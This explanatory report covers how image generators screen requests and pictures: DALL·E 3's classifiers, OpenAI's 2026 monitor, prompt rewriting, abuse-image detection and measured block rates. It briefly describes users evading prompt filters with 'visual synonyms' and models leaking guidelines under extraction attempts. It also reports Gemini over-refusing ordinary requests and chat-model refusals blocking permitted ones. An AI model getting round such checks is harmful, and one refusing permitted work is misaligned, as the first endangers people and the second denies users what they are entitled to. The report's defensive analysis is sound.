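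OpenAI has tried to improve the source itself. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT could now draw on information about registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles the details with help from state and local officials and tracks changes during the election. For the voter who asks about registering, this removes the search that turned up an old page. It would not help with a rumour about a candidate, because no office keeps an official list of correct answers to check it against.

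## How do image generators check requests and finished pictures?

As with search summaries, a harmless request for a picture can lead to a harmful result. The prompt specifies only part of the picture, and the image model fills in the rest, such as faces, clothes, poses and background, from patterns it learned in training. Some of those patterns produce pictures that the provider forbids. A prompt classifier can't prevent this because the prompt itself is harmless.

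OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes tests of the image model that the company was adding to ChatGPT. An early version sometimes turned innocent prompts into suggestive pictures, especially of women, and occasionally drew public figures whom the user had not named. In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images, or less than 2.6%, contained public figures. A blocklist of names could have stopped only the images whose prompts named the person.

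Users can also deliberately get around a prompt check by describing a forbidden scene in words that are harmless on their own. OpenAI calls these words "visual synonyms" and treats them as a weakness of input classifiers. The finished picture is harder to disguise because the forbidden content has to be visible for the user to get what they wanted.

Checking the finished picture can catch forbidden images whether the generator made them by accident or a user tricked it into making them. Providers also check requests first, since refusing a plainly forbidden one takes far less computing than generating the picture.

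### DALL·E 3's safeguards in 2023

OpenAI first tried to remove the most explicit sexual and violent pictures and some hate symbols from the training data. Its broad filters for sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material. The early model could still produce sexual content, so OpenAI had to rely heavily on the safeguards around the model to block it.

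There were five of these:

- **Refusals by ChatGPT.** Users wrote to ChatGPT, which then wrote the prompt for DALL·E 3. ChatGPT could decline to write one.
- **Prompt classifiers.** OpenAI's moderation service and similar classifiers checked the messages between the user and ChatGPT. A violation led to a refusal.
- **Blocklists.** OpenAI compiled lists of forbidden text in several categories, using its experience with DALL·E 2 and with early users.
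- **Prompt rewriting.** ChatGPT reworded requests, partly to bring them within the rules, for example by removing a public figure's name.
- **Output classifiers.** These checked the finished picture and could block it before the user saw it.

The first four safeguards check text, so a prompt that avoids suspicious wording has a fair chance of getting past all of them. Only the output classifiers check the picture itself. After the trial, OpenAI added an output classifier for public figures, along with more refusals and a longer list of names.

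Protection also depended on how someone reached the model. OpenAI's testers used both ChatGPT and the API, which did not always have the same safeguards.

### How OpenAI built a classifier for finished pictures

One of DALL·E 3's output classifiers looked for what OpenAI calls "racy" pictures, meaning those with nudity or other sexual content. It combined CLIP, an existing model that converts a picture into a list of numbers representing what it shows, with a small model that turned those numbers into a safety score. OpenAI kept CLIP fixed and trained only the small model. This takes less computation and fewer examples than training a whole image classifier, but the small model can't use any detail that CLIP's numbers leave out.

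Getting accurate labels was one of the main difficulties. At first OpenAI ran its text moderation service on the prompts and gave each picture the same label as its prompt. But an unsafe prompt can produce a safe picture, so some of the labels the classifier learned from were wrong.

Checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used a Microsoft image-analysis service to score how likely each one was to be racy. The service also gave a yes-or-no result, but OpenAI found it unreliable for its purposes. OpenAI therefore ranked the pictures by score, had people check an even sample of 1,024, and used the results to choose its own threshold for relabelling the rest. This corrected many labels, although the new ones may have carried over some of the service's errors.

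Some pictures were also difficult to classify because they were harmless except for one small area. To teach the classifier to notice such areas, OpenAI selected 100,000 racy pictures and 100,000 harmless ones, choosing examples that an earlier classifier had clearly scored as racy or harmless. OpenAI then replaced a randomly placed patch covering 20% of each harmless picture with a racy picture. A classifier trained only on these might have learned to detect the pasted patch instead of its content. OpenAI prevented this by adding a matching set in which the same patch contained another harmless picture.

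Until the last change, the classifier in use scored only a crop from the centre of each picture, so it missed the ends of wide or tall ones. The final version scored three overlapping or neighbouring crops and kept the highest score.

The table shows how each change affected recall and the false positive rate. The trial pictures came from DALL·E 3's early users, and many of the 64 hard ones had only a small offending area.

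| Version | Recall on trial pictures | Recall on 64 hard pictures | False positive rate on another test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with labels taken mainly from prompts | 73.5% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Cleaned labels | 89.8% | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 92.5% | 48.4% | 10.6% |
| Pictures with pasted patches | 92.5% | 64.1% | 10.4% |
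| Three crops | 93.9% | 78.1% | 10.4% |

The baseline caught 1 of the 64 hard pictures, and the final version caught 50. Better settings and cleaner labels account for most of the improvement on the trial pictures. The pasted patches made no difference on those, but they raised the number of hard pictures caught from 31 to 41. The extra crops then added 9 more. When OpenAI tried the same crops on the baseline, they added only 1, so examining more of the picture helped little until the classifier could recognize what was in it.

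The extra crops did not change the false positive rate, which is odd because keeping the highest of several scores should usually produce more flags, and never fewer. The pictures in that test set may have been square, which would make all three crops the same. If so, the extra crops might cause more false alarms on wide and tall pictures than the table shows.

### Regenerating a flagged picture

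Even the final version flagged about one in ten harmless pictures on that test set. The rate on everyday requests could be much lower, but blocking every flagged picture would still have left some users without a picture after an innocent request. OpenAI instead had DALL·E 3 generate a second picture, guided by the classifier.

DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture appears. When the classifier flagged a finished picture, the system sent the prompt back to the model with a special marker. The marker switched on a method based on classifier guidance, an existing technique for steering diffusion models. In its usual form, the model moves the unfinished picture *x* at each step in the direction

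∇ log *p*(*x* | prompt) + *w* ∇ log *p*(acceptable | *x*)

The first term is the direction that makes the picture more plausible for the prompt. The second is the direction that raises the classifier's confidence that the picture is acceptable. The number *w* sets how strongly the classifier steers the picture. At zero, the model makes another picture from the prompt alone. At a very high value, the picture may pass the classifier but look worse. OpenAI calls its version "bespoke" and does not give its formula or strength.

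OpenAI tested the launch version on prompts chosen to provoke unintended racy or borderline pictures, and the rate of such pictures dropped to 0.7%. The size of the improvement is unknown because OpenAI did not publish the earlier rate. Steering may not account for all of the drop, since the launch version also differed from the early one in other ways and a second attempt can succeed by chance.

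A further problem with the measurement is that OpenAI's automated tests used output classifiers to judge the pictures. If the same classifier both steered and graded a picture, the picture could have scored well only because the classifier failed to detect its faults. Independent human grading would settle this, but OpenAI does not report any for the 0.7% figure.

The method doesn't carry over directly to every later model. The image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in March 2025 produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). It has no gradual noise-removal process for a classifier to steer. OpenAI's accounts of its 2026 image systems describe blocking a forbidden picture rather than regenerating it.

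### OpenAI's design in 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, set out nearly the same sequence of checks:

1. Before the request reaches the image model, the system checks whether it breaks the policy and refuses it if so.
2. A safety reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the monitor, examines all the text and pictures supplied to the image generator. It can stop the process before the generator starts.
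3. The image model makes the picture.
4. The monitor examines the finished picture and blocks it if it breaks the policy.

OpenAI used text classifiers for the first check in Images 2.0, but for Images 2.5 it describes policy checks by a language model working from special safety prompts. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but it should make the policy easier to revise.

The monitor differs more sharply from DALL·E 3's output classifier, which learned from labelled pictures to recognize one kind of content. The monitor handles text and images, and OpenAI trained it to reason about written policies. For Images 2.5, OpenAI says the monitor also reasons about the intent of the prompt.

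Because the same model checks both the request and the picture, an error in how it applies part of the policy may affect both checks. The separate check at the start reduces this risk. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, the prompt check and the picture check each caught violations that the other missed.

A monitor that can read text is particularly useful now that image models can draw accurate diagrams with a lot of small text. Such a picture could contain dangerous instructions without showing anything violent or sexual. To test this, OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a beginner make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to be of some help.

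OpenAI responded by writing an image version of its biology policy, which the monitor applies to every input and output. It tested the monitor on 772 images in this category and reported recall and precision "comparable" to those of its text safeguards, but did not give the figures. For Images 2.5, it asked the model biology and cybersecurity questions and had it write its reasoning and answer inside a picture. The results stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk, but OpenAI kept the biology safeguard.

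Other checks run after the user has received the picture. OpenAI's automated systems and human reviewers use signals from the monitor to look for patterns of biological misuse across conversations, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved. This can catch someone whose requests each looked acceptable.

OpenAI also marks finished pictures so that people can identify them as AI-generated, though this doesn't prevent harmful pictures. It attaches information about their origin in a standard format called C2PA and, since Images 2.5, has added SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. The C2PA information is stored alongside the picture and can be lost when someone takes a screenshot, while the watermark is part of the picture.

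Even small error rates matter because people generate so many pictures. When OpenAI released its next version on 4 November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with its products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If the checks wrongly blocked 0.1% of those images, users would lose 4 million harmless pictures a week.

Checks also need to be fast. The fastest setting of Images 2.6 can produce a picture in about six seconds. A reasoning check that took four seconds, as the text guard GuardReasoner does, would make the wait two-thirds longer. OpenAI does not say how long its monitor takes. The new version also makes animated GIFs, and checking a single frame of a GIF would not be enough. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6.

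### Editing an uploaded photo

DALL·E 3 took only text, but OpenAI's later image models can also transform a picture that the user uploads. The system has to judge the picture and the instruction together. "Change the date to 12 May" is an ordinary request if the picture shows a party invitation, but the result may be a forgery if it shows a doctor's note. A text classifier would pass the instruction and an image classifier would pass the note, because each is harmless by itself.

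OpenAI's description of Images 2.5 now includes a combined analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts to detect malicious edits. The company is mainly concerned about realistic fake pictures of real people, including political and sexual ones. The same release made edits more faithful to the original photo, which helps people restore family portraits but also makes fakes more convincing.

Businesses that build their own image editors can use OpenAI's free moderation model. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model accepts text and images and shows which of the two triggered each category of harm. This helps a developer tell the user what to change, but it is less helpful for the doctor's note, where the problem comes from the combination of text and image.

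Checking the photo and the instruction together still can't determine whether the person pictured has agreed to the edit. Someone who wants to see themselves with a shaved head and someone who wants to mock a classmate could upload similar photos with the same instruction.

### Hash matching and new abuse images

Providers also use hash matching to detect known images of child sexual abuse. The software compares only short signatures of the images, so a provider can recognize one without keeping a copy.

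Bing uses two kinds of hash. MD5 calculates a signature from the exact contents of a file, so changing a single pixel changes the signature. PhotoDNA is based on the picture's visual pattern and can still find a match after resizing the image or saving it in another format. The hashes come from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

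Microsoft tracks how often it reverses a decision that was based on a hash match, for example after an appeal, but does not publish the rate. Bing may use uploaded images to train its image-matching software, so hash matching also serves to keep known abuse images out of the training data.

According to Microsoft's report for the first half of 2025, none of the 152,961 uploads that Bing blocked in that period came from Image Creator, which had no upload feature at the time. By March 2026, Microsoft described uploads as part of both Image Creator and Video Creator, and it now applies hash matching to them too. Its report for the first half of 2026 gives no new total, so there is no public figure for attempts to use known abuse images in Bing's generators.

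Hash matching misses new images, including any that an AI model has just generated. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes checking uploads with hashes to find known images and with a classifier from the child-protection organization Thorn to find ones that may be new.

In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier, which it trained and tested with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In OpenAI's evaluation on uploaded images, it would have flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, Newsroom America reported. Each flag was therefore about twice as likely to be correct, so reviewers would have to look at far fewer harmless family photos. The classifier also gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. SafetyKit, an early tester, found that it detected 90% of cases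 involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

The classifier is less likely to catch abuse images labelled as showing Black children. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the results by race that OpenAI published. The main signal caught 61.3% of these images, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups.

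If the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. The cause is unclear. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI depends on other organizations for its data, and that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap. They expect other classifiers to have similar gaps, since researchers have found such differences in text and image filters for years. Other developers have not published comparable results, so nobody outside those companies can check whether their classifiers do.

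Organizations must combine the new classifier with human review. To get access, they need a way to examine flagged images and report them to the authorities, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST's free review tool, Coop, meets this requirement and also supports hash matching and Google's Content Safety API, so a small company can use several detection methods without building its own system.

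### How much Microsoft discloses about Bing's image checks

Microsoft publishes less about the checks in Bing Image Creator than OpenAI does about ChatGPT Images. The table compares OpenAI's 2026 system cards and child safety page with Microsoft's EU report for the first half of 2026.

| Stage | ChatGPT Images | Bing Image Creator |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Language-model policy check, then the monitor | Classifiers and content filters |
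| Uploaded picture | Monitor, hash matching and a classifier for new abuse images | Hash matching |
| Finished picture | Monitor | Not described |
| Published test results | Rates on prompts designed to break the policy | Names of the metrics, without values |

Microsoft's EU report does not describe checks on finished pictures, but this is weak evidence that Bing does not perform them. The report covers content that users provide, and Microsoft states in it that the output of its AI features is not user-provided content. Microsoft therefore had no obligation to describe output checks there, though it could have, as it did with prompt classifiers.

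The missing information matters more now that Image Creator's default model has changed. In September 2025 Microsoft still wrote that OpenAI's DALL·E models powered Image Creator, but the default is now Microsoft's own MAI Image 2.5. Microsoft trained that model separately, so OpenAI's filtering of DALL·E 3's training data has no effect on it, and the 0.7% result does not apply to the pictures Bing's users get today.

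## Why do image systems rewrite the user's request, and what can go wrong?

An image system can accept a user's request, refuse it or change it. In prompt rewriting, a language model follows the provider's instructions to edit or expand the user's words before the image model receives them.

Image systems rewrite short requests to add detail, which often makes the picture more attractive. The language model that does the rewriting can also remove anything the provider forbids and keep the rest, so the user still gets a picture.

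With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT did the rewriting under its metaprompt. In 2023 OpenAI described these changes:

- adding detail to a vague request;
- removing the names of public figures;
- describing branded objects in generic terms;
- specifying who appears in a scene when the user has not said.

### A harmless request before and after

Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for businesses that used DALL·E 3 on Azure, gives an example of the first kind. The user asks for a "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The rewritten prompt, 86 words long, keeps the watercolour and the skyline but adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, green parks, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier.

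None of these additions is related to safety. Many users would probably like the richer picture, but someone who wanted a few plain brushstrokes would get an elaborate sunset.

Azure's content filters ran after the rewriting, so a filter might pass a request it would otherwise have blocked if the language model had already replaced a forbidden name. Customers could not turn off or adjust the rewriting. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure in March 2026.

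### Names and faces

In one of OpenAI's examples, a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became a request for "a political leader" doing the same. In another, which asked for Nelson Mandela in a superhero suit, his name became "a well-respected elderly black politician". A description can identify someone almost as clearly as a name, so the system still needed the output classifier for public figures.

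Rewriting also did not replace refusals. OpenAI tested the launch version on 500 requests from its trial that were likely to produce images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component refused another 29.0%. Another 36.5% produced a picture without a public figure, and rewriting can be responsible for at most that share.

The rules for rewriting depend on the provider's policy, which can change. In 2025 OpenAI replaced its blanket restrictions on public figures with a way for them to opt out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

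In OpenAI's trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. To correct this bias in the model, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to specify who appears in a scene, so that a request such as "A portrait of a veterinarian" would lead to descriptions of a wider range of people.

Prompt wording was an imprecise way to control the race of the people depicted. One test scene showed a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the model tended to make the violinist Asian too, although the prompt did not mention her race. Describing him as African did not have the same effect.

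### How well DALL·E 3's rewriting followed the rules

OpenAI compared several ways of rewriting requests. It scored each on a set of tasks that represented the behaviour it wanted, mainly in how prompts described people. In some versions, ChatGPT wrote the prompt and a second language model rewrote it.

| Second rewriting | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
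| By GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| By a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI says the scores are meaningful only when compared with each other, so 64.0 does not mean that 36% of the rewritten prompts broke the rules. Better instructions alone raised the score by 3.2 points. Rewriting the prompts a second time raised it by more than 10 points with either set of instructions. The highest score came from GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, after OpenAI trained it for the task.

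OpenAI nevertheless launched DALL·E 3 with the tuned instructions alone, because a second model would have made the system slower and more complex. It knowingly accepted more rewriting errors as a result, which may have been reasonable when the typical error was an unwanted detail in a picture.

### When the rewriting changes the meaning

Some early errors were comical. In a scene showing a kingdom of potatoes ruled by tiny potato kings, the rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to the crowd of potato citizens. ChatGPT had applied a rule about describing people to a picture that did not need people.

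A small change to a prompt can also affect several parts of an image. Adding only the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed both the man and the blurred scenery behind him. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could alter a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and go against what the user wanted.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much prompt rewriting hinders users who know exactly what they want. They asked people to reproduce a target picture as closely as they could in at least ten attempts. The analysis covered 1,893 participants, each randomly assigned to one of three systems: the older DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. Participants did not know that the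 system might change their words.

DALL·E 3 produced closer matches than DALL·E 2, but rewriting removed 58% of that advantage. Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. The true loss may be slightly higher, because the hidden instruction did not prevent all rewriting in the comparison group.

Copying a picture is an unusually hard test for rewriting, because any added detail is likely to be wrong. Someone who just wants an attractive birthday card might prefer the image made from the rewritten prompt. But in the experiment, about half of the improvement from DALL·E 2 to DALL·E 3 came from people learning to write better prompts for the new model. People have a harder time learning this when the system changes each prompt without telling them.

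### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini made a much more damaging mistake about who should appear in a picture. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people three weeks after adding it. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had been outraged by historically false pictures, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google senior vice president whose responsibilities included Search, gave the company's explanation. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. He identified two failures:

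- The tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not show a range of people.
- Over time, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some ordinary requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

Raghavan said that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that. He did not say whether the tuning rewrote prompts, changed the model or did both, or why the model became more cautious. The first failure still resembles the potato kingdom, because a default meant for open requests was applied where the subject already determined who should appear.

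Other image models make the same error when they receive similar instructions. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, an open image model, for pictures of participants in real historical events. They then added a phrase asking for diverse groups and compared the faces with the historical record. The added phrases lowered factual accuracy by 11.03% on average.

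The models were often wrong even without the phrase. DALL·E 3 was right about whether a given racial group was present 64.9% of the time, and the phrase lowered this to about 56.5%. Wan and colleagues then had a language model look up the event on Wikipedia and add what it found to the prompt, which raised the figure to about 69%. A classifier judged race from the generated faces, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the changes. The result suggests that rewriting can correct historical errors as well as cause them, if the language model checks the facts first.

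Later in 2024, Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again with a new image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better test sets and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, but does not explain how the company fixed the historical errors. Gemini still would not produce realistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, or excessively violent or sexual scenes.

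ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, has a thinking mode that can search the web and turn a basic prompt into what OpenAI calls a "well-researched" picture. This could prevent some historical errors, but a mistaken web page could introduce new ones.

### Softening a request or blocking it

When a request is harmful, an image system can refuse it or produce a milder picture. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro tended to soften such requests, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tended either to block them or to produce something harmful.

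The researchers sent both models 315 openly harmful prompts from the T2ISafety test set. They counted a result as safe if the model refused or if another model judged the picture harmless. The safe rate was 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5. Both refused about 21% of the prompts, so the difference came from the pictures they produced. Nano Banana Pro made harmless pictures for about 31% of all prompts, and Seedream for about 19%. The paper's summary gives higher safe rates for the same test, 60.00% and 47.94%, without explaining the discrepancy, but the gap between the models is still about 12 points.

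Softening gave the better of two poor results, but nearly half of the prompts still produced a harmful picture. When softening fell short, Nano Banana Pro might leave out the blood but keep the dangerous scene, or express a hateful idea as a caricature. Ma and colleagues inferred the two approaches from the pictures, without access to the systems' internal steps, so the softening could come from rewriting, from the image model's training or from both.

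Rewriting can also help with harmless requests that a filter would wrongly refuse. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword harmless prompts that looked suspicious, then checked by hand whether each new version kept the original meaning.

| Subject of the harmless prompts | Refused by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT before rewriting | Refused after rewriting | Rewritten prompts that kept their meaning |
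|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 74.0% | 3.0% | 44.0% |
| Sexual content | 36.5% | 7.0% | 66.2% |

Rewriting almost eliminated refusals of prompts about illegal activities, but more than half of the rewritten prompts no longer asked for the same thing. The resulting picture may be no more useful to the user than a refusal. Cheng and colleagues found that adding a harmless context, such as an educational purpose, usually preserved the meaning, while replacing the sensitive words often distorted it.

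A refusal at least makes clear that the system did not do what the user asked, so the user can rephrase the request, appeal or try another product. Rewriting is more useful when the forbidden part is incidental, such as a brand name on a cup in the background. When the forbidden part is the point of the picture, removing it leaves the user with something they did not ask for.

In describing the safeguards in ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI mentions refusals and blocking but not rewriting. Yet 77.0% of the prompts that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden pictures resulted in safe ones. Something in the system evidently makes many of these requests milder, but OpenAI does not say what.

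### Should users know that their request has changed?

The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called rewriting "a stealth moderation system". The main argument for telling users about rewriting is that they cannot correct a change they don't know about. They may blame their own wording or the image model instead. Disclosure would also let outsiders examine a provider's rules directly instead of guessing them from strange pictures.

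There are also reasons not to show every change. Few people who ask for a picture of a skyline want to read an 86-word description of it first. A warning could make someone who innocently mentioned a celebrity feel accused. Showing the exact changes could also help people get around the safeguards, because they could see which words the system removes and try others.

Existing services for developers disclose some of this. Azure returned the rewritten prompt with each DALL·E 3 picture, so a developer could display it, though the user of the finished app might never see it. Google's rewriting for several Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 models is on by default, but developers can turn it off, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. Google returns the new text only if the original was under 30 words, so the changes stay hidden from people who write long, careful prompts, who are likely to care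 most about the wording.

A provider could list added details, such as the sunset over Seattle, behind an optional link, but show a short notice when it changes the meaning of a request by removing a name or changing who appears in the picture. The notice would not have to reveal the full rewritten prompt, so it would be little help to someone trying to evade the rules.

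## How much harmful content do the layers stop?

An image system can refuse a request, soften it or block the finished picture, and a chat assistant has similar options. The amount of harmful material that reaches users therefore depends on more than the recall of one classifier. To measure a whole system, testers send requests through all its safeguards, collect what a user would have received and judge whether it breaks the provider's policy. The result depends heavily on which requests they send and who judges the outputs.

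### How Microsoft measured Bing Chat

Red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. In *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*, a Microsoft Research podcast interview, Wallach, who led the research on harmful content for Bing Chat, describes how her team tried to measure that frequency. The team had already spent eight months on a framework for measuring unfair treatment of social groups by AI systems. For Bing Chat, it extended the framework to long conversations and other kinds of harm.

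Existing public test sets were of little use, so Wallach's team found it easier to start from scratch. Many combined quite different problems under a general heading such as "toxicity", without a clear definition, and they didn't take the product into account. For instance, a chatbot may need to describe violence when it recaps a film's plot, but it should never threaten anyone.

The resulting method, which Microsoft outlined in 2023, had four steps:

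1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that could lead to a particular harm. One was a question about how to convince a sister that dating a certain kind of person is wrong, with blanks that the team could fill to test for prejudice about ethnicity or sexuality.
2. A language model played the part of a user and held conversations with Bing that followed the templates.
3. GPT-4 labelled the conversations, using guidelines adapted from those that expert linguists use. The team revised the guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's.
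4. Microsoft calculated a score from the labels for how well Bing avoided harmful content.

Because the measurement was mostly automated, Microsoft could repeat it after any change to the product or a safeguard. Microsoft did not publish the scores.

Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI*, set out the same approach in a general form and gave some results. The authors worked at Microsoft, and Wallach was one of them. In their framework, experts first define what counts as a defect, such as violent content with a severity of 7 or more on a ten-point scale. The main result is then

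defect rate = conversations with a defect ÷ all conversations tested

The framework was tested on three unnamed models, with GPT-4 playing the user and labelling the results. Defect rates were 17.1% to 17.7% for violent content, 13.2% to 14.9% for hateful content and 1.3% to 1.5% for sexual content. The models differed much more on other tests. One reproduced protected song lyrics in 45.8% of tests, compared with 17.9% for each of the other two. The same model revealed its guidelines in 79.4% of attempts to extract them, compared with 51.5% and 53% for the others.

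The templates steer the conversation towards harm, so a rate of 17% does not mean that one in six ordinary conversations turns violent. Magooda and colleagues treat defect rates as relative. The rates are useful for comparing two systems on the same test, or one system before and after a change, but not for estimating how much harm occurs in the world.

A defect rate of 0% means that the system passed every test in the set, but it could still fail on other requests. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system passes all of *n* tests, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A system that passes all of 300 tests could therefore still fail on about 1% of similar requests.

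### How far to trust a model's labels

Magooda and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgement by having people and GPT-4 rate the same 266 answers from 1 to 5 for groundedness, meaning how well the supplied documents supported each answer. The human and GPT-4 scores were the same for 60% of the answers, within one point of each other for 80.5%, and within two points for 93.6%.

The looser measures count many chance matches as agreement. Two raters who picked scores at random would give the same score 20% of the time, scores within one point 52% of the time, and scores within two points 76% of the time. GPT-4 did much better than that, but it differed from the human score by at least two points on about one answer in five. The researchers had not yet measured how often people agreed with each other, so it is unknown whether a second person would have done better.

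GPT-4 also sometimes gave the same conversation different labels on different runs, or justified a label by citing text that was not in the conversation. To deal with the varying labels, the researchers ran the labelling several times, for example five or seven, and took the most common result. This removes random errors but not consistent ones, such as a slur the model does not recognize and will probably miss on every run.

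The simulated user may also not write the way people from some groups do, in which case the test will underestimate harm to them. Magooda and colleagues recommend treating the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound, mainly because a missed harm is likely to matter more than a false alarm. That caution is sensible, but it doesn't show that the measured amount is too low, and they also say that a model can label too much content as harmful.

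### OpenAI's test of 4o image generation

A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect over-blocking. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's built-in image generator in March 2025, it published figures for both harmful output and over-blocking. These were the share of results that were not unsafe and the share of permitted requests that the system did not refuse.

OpenAI used three sets of prompts. The first was an automated test built from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get forbidden pictures. The second contained thousands of artificial conversations covering each part of the policy. The third contained written prompts that reflected real-world situations. OpenAI ran each set twice, first with only prompt and output blocking, and then with the chat model also able to refuse.

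| Test set | Safeguards | Not unsafe | Permitted requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Blocking only | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Outside testers | Blocking and chat-model refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Artificial conversations | Blocking only | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Artificial conversations | Blocking and chat-model refusals | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Blocking only | 92.9% | 99.6% |
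| Real-world scenarios | Blocking and chat-model refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' conversations, chat-model refusals reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, stopping about a third of what the other checks had let through. But they raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. The trade-off was worse on the artificial conversations, where unsafe results fell by only 0.6 percentage points and wrongful refusals rose by 6.9 points.

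The effect of chat-model refusals on permitted requests also varied by subject. For the outside testers' 364 requests about erotic content, adding these refusals raised the safe share from 97.1% to 97.9% and lowered the share of permitted requests that went through from 91.2% to 88.4%. That drop of 2.8 points is a third of the overall drop of 8.5, so the chat model must have wrongly refused requests more often on some other subjects.

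Chat-model refusals made little difference to the real-world scenarios in either direction. Wrongful refusals were rare there, probably because fewer of the permitted requests resembled forbidden ones. Oddly, though, this set had the highest rate of unsafe results, about 7%. OpenAI says it used examples from across its safety categories to represent what the system encountered in production. If it chose prompts on sensitive subjects, the 7% would apply only to those subjects, not to all the pictures people make. OpenAI does not say how many prompts were in this set or how it selected them.

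OpenAI also tested one of the classifiers separately. At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit realistic photos of children, so this classifier sorted uploads into those with a realistic child, a realistic adult or no realistic person. On a test set of almost 4,000 images, it recognized 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults, and 80% of its "child" labels were correct. OpenAI had tuned it to choose "child" in doubtful cases, which protects children but prevents some young-looking adults from editing pictures of themselves.

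### How much a second check adds

Two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, as in the earlier example, but 5% if the second misses half of what the first missed. In general,

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Each classifier has a recall of 90% in both cases, so a provider that publishes only each check's recall leaves out the number that determines how well the checks work together.

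OpenAI published enough about ChatGPT Images 2.0 to work out how much harmful content its layers stop. In April 2026 it ran prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, had a reasoning model judge the results, and measured how many of the forbidden pictures each check would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and the thinking mode, in which the model reasons before generating an image.

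| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all generated | 0.9% | 0.8% |

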